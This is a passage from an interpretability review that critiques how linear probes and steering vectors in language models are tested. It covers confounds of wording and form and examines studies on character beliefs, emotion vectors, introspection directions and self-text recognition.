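The manager-clerk set is well suited to this because the model can answer "Who does Anna think is at fault?" with a name. A researcher could take a text in which Anna blames Ben and add the direction for self-directed blame. If the direction represents the object, the answer should change from "Ben" to "Anna". If it represents only the form, adding it is more likely to affect grammar, for example by making "herself" more probable after the next verb. The researcher could also ablate the direction. If it represents the object, the model should then become worse at naming the object but still answer other questions about the text.

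A shift in the answer means little without controls. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared steering directions with three alternatives:

- random directions of the same length, to show whether any push of that size has the effect;
- directions from the same examples with shuffled labels, to show whether the procedure itself produces it;
- directions that disturb the model's output on unrelated prompts to the same degree, to show whether general disruption is enough.

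The real directions shifted behaviour the intended way by 0.124 on average, and all three controls stayed near zero. This is good evidence that the contrast between the two classes mattered. But it does not separate form from object, because shuffling the labels of "herself" and "him" sentences removes both the difference in form and the difference in object.

The answer format can also be a confound. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) measured steering under several ways of coding the answers. The average standardised effect was 4.94 with the original coding and about zero when the researchers reversed it. A direction that changed only the content of the model's answer should have kept its effect. In the manager-clerk test, researchers should therefore also swap the names and any answer letters.

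*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) explains that if a model's errors fall mostly in one class, a direction computed from the difference between its successes and failures largely captures the difference between the two labels. Adding that direction pushes the model towards one answer regardless of the question. The study tests for this by applying the direction to a different rule of inference. Extracting the direction with principal component analysis instead of a difference in means did not help.

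A failed intervention is not conclusive either, because a model may use information about the object even if changing the probe's direction has no effect. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), probes detected which values a text emphasised fairly well (a mean F1 score of 0.78), but their directions were almost perpendicular to the steering directions, with cosines of 0.01 to 0.09. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced which parts of a model contribute to a probe's score and which contribute to the model's next word. Disabling the parts that mattered only for the next word changed that word in 92% to 100% of cases and left the probe's score almost unchanged.

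### What a direction picks up besides its concept

*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) is the most thorough recent test of surface properties in steering directions. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues steered four open-weight models while the models played two games and filled in two questionnaires. In one game, players turn over cards to win points and risk hitting a losing card. In the other, they pump up a balloon that may burst.

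Some directions came from opposed instructions about risk, such as "Take maximum risks. Flip as many cards as possible" and its cautious counterpart. Others came from the model's own decisions in the games, without any written instruction. Both kinds made the models play more riskily. But the instruction also mentions a large quantity, so the researchers built twelve control directions for surface properties. Among the contrasts were:

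- "Always turn over many cards" and "Always turn over few cards", for an instruction about quantity;
- "I counted 47 books on the shelf" and "2 books on the shelf", for a quantity without an instruction;
- "I turned over 12 cards from the deck" and "I opened 12 boxes from the crate", for the vocabulary of the game with the number held constant.

In all four models, the direction from the risk command was closer to the direction for "many cards" (cosines of 0.24 to 0.45) than to a direction from another instruction about risk (0.10 to 0.38). Although "many cards" contains no mention of risk, its direction also changed behaviour in the card game more than the risk command did (2.9 against 1.9). The vocabulary control had no notable effect on any of the four measures, so the quantity seems to matter more than the words for cards.

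The researchers then removed the control directions from each steering vector v. With q_i as perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the controls, the new vector is

v − Σ (v·q_i) q_i.

The vectors from instructions kept 32% of their effect on behaviour (95% confidence interval 18% to 47%), while those from the model's own choices kept 74% (69% to 80%). At every dose tested, the remaining effect of the instruction vectors did not exceed the threshold the researchers had set from random directions. The exact share they kept is uncertain, since another way of averaging gives 14%, but most of their effect evidently depended on what they shared with the controls.

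Some of that effect may be real. In this game, turning over many cards is taking a risk, and Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge that the cues may express part of the intended strategy. Guilt is similarly hard to separate from self-blame. The study's controls are also incomplete, and Kocielnik and colleagues note that any shortcut they missed would inflate the remaining effect.

They also removed the twelve directions from the model's activations instead of from the steering vector. This abolished the effect of steering on the questionnaires, while removing twelve random directions preserved a median of 99% of it. When the researchers edited only the vectors, the ones for self-report had kept 64% to 66% of their effect. Editing a vector tests whether its effect depends on what it shares with the controls, whereas editing the activations tests whether the model needs the twelve directions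 to produce the effect. Editing the activations also changed the answers of unsteered models, so the loss of the steering effect may only show that the model needs these directions to fill in a questionnaire.

A study of blame could use the same procedure, with control directions for emphatic reflexives, grammatical person, the number of people in the text, and odd wording. The researcher would derive each control direction from neutral sentences and remove it from the blame direction before testing the blame direction on a new form.

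### Which method addresses which confound

The table shows whether each method would reveal that a result came from something other than the object.

| Method | Word for the object | Other cues in the text | Memorising by the probe | Oddness of self-directed sentences | Information the model does not use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager-clerk set | yes | single words and sentences | only with new people and roles | no | no |
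| Training on one form, testing on another | yes | only cues the forms do not share | yes, with new people | yes, if the training sentences sound natural | no |
| Form-only baseline | yes | cues that also occur in the neutral sentences | no | partly | no |
| Control task | no | no | partly | no | no |
| Static word embeddings | yes | single words | no | no | no |
| Erasing the form direction | linear traces only | only cues correlated with the form | no | no | no |
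| Removing control directions from a steering vector | if a control covers it | if a control covers them | no | if a control covers it | no |
| Steering and ablation | only if the predicted effects differ | only if the predicted effects differ | partly | no | yes |

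## Do probes for beliefs, emotions and self-reference face the same problem?

Researchers have also trained probes to distinguish a character's belief from the facts, one speaker's emotion from the other's, and a model's account of itself from its account of a lake. Reflexive pronouns matter little in these studies, but other features of the wording can reveal the answer. Most of the probes also test who holds a state rather than whom or what it is about. If Noor and her coworker disagree about what is in a pitcher, both beliefs are about the pitcher, and a probe has to detect who holds which belief.

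### A character's belief and the facts of the story

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave Mistral-7B-Instruct short stories from BigToM, a set of tests about what characters know. In one of them, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces it with almond milk. Noor either sees this or does not. The researchers then added a statement about the pitcher and labelled it twice, once for Noor and once for an all-knowing observer:

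| End of the story | Statement | True for the observer | True for Noor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | The pitcher contains almond milk | yes | yes |
| Noor sees the swap | The pitcher contains oat milk | no | no |
| Noor does not see the swap | The pitcher contains almond milk | yes | no |
| Noor does not see the swap | The pitcher contains oat milk | no | yes |

Each attention head had its own linear probe, trained on the head's output at the last token. Many of the probes predicted the observer's label accurately. Most did no better than guessing on Noor's label, but a group in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy.

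Both probes receive the same texts, so no pronoun or name can indicate whether the label is for Noor or the observer. This is an advantage over pairs such as "herself" and "him". But the observer's label depends only on the statement. In this story, the true statement names the milk that appeared last, and the false one names the milk that Noor poured. A probe could predict the observer's label from that difference.

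Zhu and colleagues interpret the observer's belief as the model's own, but nothing in the story refers to the model, and the label records only whether a statement is true in the story. The result shows that the model represents the facts separately from Noor's view of them. Calling the facts a belief of the "self" is an additional assumption.

Noor's label is harder to predict because it is the exclusive or of whether she sees the swap and which milk the statement names. A linear probe can predict it only if the model has already combined the two, which may explain why probes on most heads failed.

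The combination need not involve Noor's mind, though. Llama-2-13B appeared to represent an exclusive or of "not" and the name at the start of a text, even though it had no evident use for it. Mistral might similarly combine "not" with the truth of the statement. To test this, a researcher could end the story with "Noor sees the swap but the customer does not" or "The customer sees the swap but Noor does not". Both endings contain the same words, so if the order of the names also varied, the probe would need information about who saw what.

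*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on 12 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Accuracy for the observer's belief approached 100%, and even the smallest model reached 95%. Such a small model probably doesn't follow the plot well, so this is some evidence that a shallow cue is enough for the probe to succeed. For the character's belief, the best probes reached around 80% on Llama-2-13B and 60% on Pythia-12B. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy by up to 29 points in the smaller models.

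Bortoletto and colleagues ran two controls. Shuffling the labels reduced the probes' accuracy to chance. The probes retained most of their accuracy when restricted to the directions in which the activations vary most. They conclude that the probes capture structured beliefs rather than spurious correlations.

These controls address memorising, so they do not support the second half of that conclusion. Shuffling the labels breaks their connection with the wording as well as with Noor's belief, so a probe that relied on the wording would also fall to chance. Keeping fewer directions makes memorising harder, but the remaining directions may well still capture the effect of a word such as "not". The main text reports no baseline that uses only the wording.

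Their tests with altered prompts are more informative about the confound. Adding ten random tokens before the statement, or adding a statement from another story, generally lowered accuracy for the character's belief, even though neither change affects what Noor believes. Stating her initial belief raised accuracy. Accuracy for the observer's belief stayed high, at around 95% even with the statement from another story.

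Both groups also tried to change the models' answers. Without intervention, Mistral answered 95% of questions correctly when the character's belief was true and 33% when it was false. Adding the direction from the probe for the character's belief barely changed these figures (96% and 30%). Adding a direction for "true for the character, false for the observer" lowered accuracy on true-belief questions to 85% and raised it on false-belief questions to 66%. This pattern may partly be because the direction pushed the model towards the outdated answer regardless of what the character saw.

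Bortoletto and colleagues succeeded more clearly with vectors computed from contrasting answers. In Llama-2-13B-chat, accuracy rose from 84% to 97% for true beliefs and from 56% to 94% for false ones. Pushing the model towards one kind of answer could not have improved both. But the vectors also helped with stories that involved an irrelevant event, such as a musician starting to play. They may therefore help the models answer BigToM questions in general, not just take another person's perspective.

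The same problem arises with video. In *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) probed models given videos of two characters moving between rooms in a grid world, where closed doors block their view. Probes on many attention heads separated correct from incorrect examples. But an example counted as correct only if both its point of view and its conclusion were right. Part of a probe's score could therefore come from detecting whose view the video showed, without any information about what that character believed.

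### Whose emotion does a vector represent?

Researchers can use emotions to test whether a model has a special representation for its own side of a conversation. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) examined this in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote 1,200 stories for each of 171 emotions without naming the emotion. The researchers averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. They asked for stories in both the first and third person, so grammatical person should be a poor cue for any particular emotion.

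These vectors represent which emotion is relevant to a passage but not who has it. The researchers therefore generated dialogues between a human and an AI assistant and assigned an emotion to each at random. They computed four sets of vectors:

| Whose emotion | On the human's turn | On the Assistant's turn |
|---|---|---|
| Human's | present speaker | other speaker |
| Assistant's | other speaker | present speaker |

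The two sets of vectors for the present speaker were very similar, and so were the two for the other speaker. But the present speaker's vectors were nearly perpendicular to the other speaker's. The pattern remained when the researchers replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2".

The vectors therefore follow the conversational role rather than the Assistant. This separates two of the possible holders of a state, the Assistant persona and whoever is speaking. A probe trained only on the Assistant's turns could not tell them apart. Sofroniew and colleagues do not rule out that the model also has Assistant-specific representations that they failed to find.

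The similarity between the two sets for the present speaker is stronger evidence than the right angle between the present speaker's directions and the other speaker's. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually almost perpendicular, so the angle shows only that the model does not reuse one direction for both speakers.

The wording also differs between the cases, because angry speakers express anger in their own words, while the listener's turn reflects it mostly through a reaction, such as "I'm sorry you're upset". If the researchers subtracted the average across emotions here too, they would remove any effect of "I" or "you" that was the same for every emotion, but not the effect of reactions that differ between emotions.

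Steering suggests that such reactions are part of the vectors. When the researchers gave the model only the greeting "Hi, Claude." and added the vector for an angry other speaker, the model apologised. The present-speaker vectors closest to this one were "sorry" (cosine 0.36), "guilty" (0.34) and "docile" (0.33). Sofroniew and colleagues warn that the model may have written more convincing dialogues when the two emotions fitted together, which would weaken the random assignment.

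An apology also suggests that the anger is directed at the listener. The experiment varied who was angry but did not separately vary whom they were angry with. A direction labelled "the other speaker is angry" could therefore represent "the other speaker is angry with me". Separating the two would require half of the angry speakers to be angry with an absent third person.

Another of their experiments comes closer to keeping the wording constant. In each of 16 scenarios, two people had different emotions, and a later sentence mentioned both people again. When "her" referred to a calm friend, for example, the vector for "calm" was low in the early layers and rose in the later ones, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low. "Her" could refer equally well to a calm or an angry friend, so the model must have retrieved the emotion from the context. This is good evidence that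 the model links emotions to people, although the sample is small.

Sofroniew and colleagues also show why the choice of token matters. They wrote eight prompts in which the user's emotion would not suit the reply. Probe values at the reply position had almost no correlation with those at the end of the user's message (r = 0.11), but they predicted the emotions in the model's answer well (r = 0.87, against 0.59 for values at the end of the message). A probe at the reply position may therefore be detecting the tone of the coming answer.

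Even on the user's own turn, an emotion vector may not represent the user's emotion. In one prompt, a user feels great after taking either 1,000 mg or 8,000 mg of the painkiller Tylenol. With the dangerous 8,000 mg dose, the "terrified" vector rose in the later layers, although the user was cheerful. The two versions were worded almost identically, so this is evidence that the vector responds to meaning. But a high score does not show that anyone in the text is terrified.

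The researchers then looked for a lasting representation of a character's emotion, including emotions that the character hid or had no reason to express. A linear probe picked the correct emotion out of 15 in 39% to 83% of held-out examples, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with 7% for guessing. But when the researchers applied it to ordinary documents, the highest-scoring passages had little emotional content. They suspect that the probe had learned peculiarities of its training data. One possible source is the introduction to each dialogue, which described the character's feelings and may have left traces at later tokens.

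### What does the introspection direction compare?

The direction for "self-referential processing" in *When Models Examine Themselves* comes from a single word, "glint". Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote ten texts in which it examined its own processing and reported any "glints" of recognition, and ten about light that "glints" off a lake at sunrise. The direction is the difference between the two groups' mean activations at this word. These activations were more similar within each group (average cosines of 0.96 and 0.97) than between them (0.53).

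Using the same word in both groups keeps the spelling constant, but the meaning changes from a moment of recognition to a flash of light, and the neighbouring words, topic and task change too. The activations also came from the last layer, where they largely determine the next word, so the direction probably includes the difference between typical continuations such as "of recognition" and "off the water".

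The study then tested the direction on 20 introspective and 20 other prompts without the original vocabulary. Their average projections differed by 4.27 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 3.08 to 6.51). If the projections are normally distributed with equal spread, this difference corresponds to an AUC of about 0.999. An earlier test with five prompts per group had found a larger difference, 8.87 standard deviations, which the study attributes to the small sample.

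The study's example of an introspective prompt is "Examine what happens inside you when processing: 'What are you?'", and its example of the other kind is "Describe what happens when water freezes". Only the first contains "you" or mentions a mind, and the verbs differ. A direction for the second person, for mental vocabulary or for requests to examine something could separate the two. The large effect size cannot show how much each cue contributes, which depends on how consistently the cue occurs in the remaining prompts.

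A better comparison would keep the task the same and change whose processing it concerns. A prompt could introduce two language models, A and B, and state whether the model reading it is A or B. "Examine what happens inside model A" would then refer to the reader if it is A, and to another model if it is B. If the direction represents self-reference, it should separate these two versions even though the request is the same.

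Steering provides some evidence that the direction does more than add introspective words. Steering increased these words when the model examined itself, but produced almost none when the model wrote code or recipes or explained photosynthesis. But these tasks are all far from introspection. Having the model explain how another mind works would be a harder test, because the explanation needs much of the same vocabulary.

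The study's main result does use a control for vocabulary. In 50 runs of Llama-3.1-70B, the model used "loop" and related words more often when the size of its activations was more similar from one token to the next (r = 0.44). In texts about things such as roller coasters, where these words were nine times as frequent, the correlation was only 0.05 (p = 0.82), so the frequency of the words doesn't explain the correlation. But if this p-value comes from the standard test, there were only about two dozen of these texts, and a difference this large between the correlations would arise by chance about one time in ten. The two groups also differed in topic, so this control has the same gap as the comparison of "glint".

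### Recognising one's own writing

"Self" can also mean the model as the writer of a text. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8B-Instruct*, asked the model whether it or a human had written a summary or a continuation of an article. Given one text at a time, the model answered correctly in 52% to 66% of cases, depending on the dataset. The version without chat training performed at chance.

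Length was an important cue. The model's own texts were longer than the human texts in three of the four datasets. When the researchers equalised the lengths, the model lost most or all of its ability to distinguish its texts from those of other models, though it could still distinguish them from human writing. The idea that the model recognises a style chat models share explains these results at least as well as the idea that it recognises its own writing.

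To find a vector for authorship, the researchers used 290 pairs in which the model had correctly identified both the human text and its own. They subtracted the average activation for the human texts from the average for the model's texts. The two classes therefore differ in who wrote the text, its style and the judgement the model is about to give. The researchers balanced the answer letters so that "A" did not always stand for the model.

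They also tried to remove the effect of grammatical form. They computed a "nuisance" vector from prompts that made the model answer "A" or "B", "Yes" or "No", and a first-person or third-person word, then removed the part of the authorship vector that lay along it. Few studies of the self include such a control, but a single vector may not be enough to remove all three contrasts. Suppose the contrasts correspond to three perpendicular directions of equal length, and the nuisance vector is their sum. A vector entirely along the pronoun direction would then keep about 82% of its length after the removal.

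After this step, the authorship vector still favoured words such as "my" and "I" in one direction and "their" and "other" in the opposite direction. The removal may have been incomplete, or first-person words may be part of how the model represents authorship. Perry's argument about "I" makes the second possibility plausible, but the experiment cannot distinguish between the two.

Adding the vector made the model claim authorship of practically any text, and subtracting it made the model deny authorship. Ackerman and Panickssery checked whether the vector simply made the model more agreeable by trying it on an unrelated yes-or-no question about names. At the most effective layer, adding the vector had no effect and subtracting it had a modest effect. They suggest that the negative direction means "not self" and therefore resembles other kinds of negation.

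In their most useful intervention, they added the vector only to the activations of the text the model was judging, not at the point where it answered, and the model became more likely to claim the text as its own. The wording cannot explain this change because the text and the question were the same with and without the vector. But the vector came from texts with different styles, so it may make a text seem more like a chat model's output, from which the model then infers that it wrote the text.

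A researcher could vary authorship without changing the text by placing the same paragraph in either an earlier Assistant turn or a user's message. The model would then have to determine from the conversation who wrote it. The markers at the start of each turn would still differ, so the test would also need conversations in which the user quotes something the Assistant wrote.

### What each comparison holds constant

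| Comparison | What changes | Is the wording constant? |
|---|---|---|
| Character's and observer's belief | whose view determines the label | yes |
| Character who sees an event or misses it | what the character knows | no, one version contains "not" |
| Present and other speaker's emotion | whose emotion defines the vector | no, expressions and reactions differ |
| Person mentioned again | which emotion the context links to the person | nearly, at the word that refers to the person |
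| Self-examination and a lake | topic, task and meaning of "glint" | only the word "glint" |
| Model's and human's writing | author, style and judgement | no |
| Same text with and without the authorship vector | the activations | yes, but so is the actual author |

The introspection direction has the weakest control for wording. The authorship vector started from a similar contrast but was tested better. The belief probes and the emotions linked to "her" come closest to changing the individual without changing the words, but neither varies whom an attitude is about. The redirected insults in the study of a pain direction do vary this, but they also change the pronoun.

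Adapted belief stories could close this gap. Suppose Noor knocks over the pitcher without noticing and blames whoever did it. For the statement "Noor is the person she blames", the observer's label is "yes" and Noor's is "no". If she did notice, both labels are "yes". A probe for the observer's label would detect whether the holder and object are the same individual, and a probe for Noor's label would detect whether she recognises herself as the object. The stories would need versions in which the coworker spilled the milk, since otherwise the observer's label would always be "yes".
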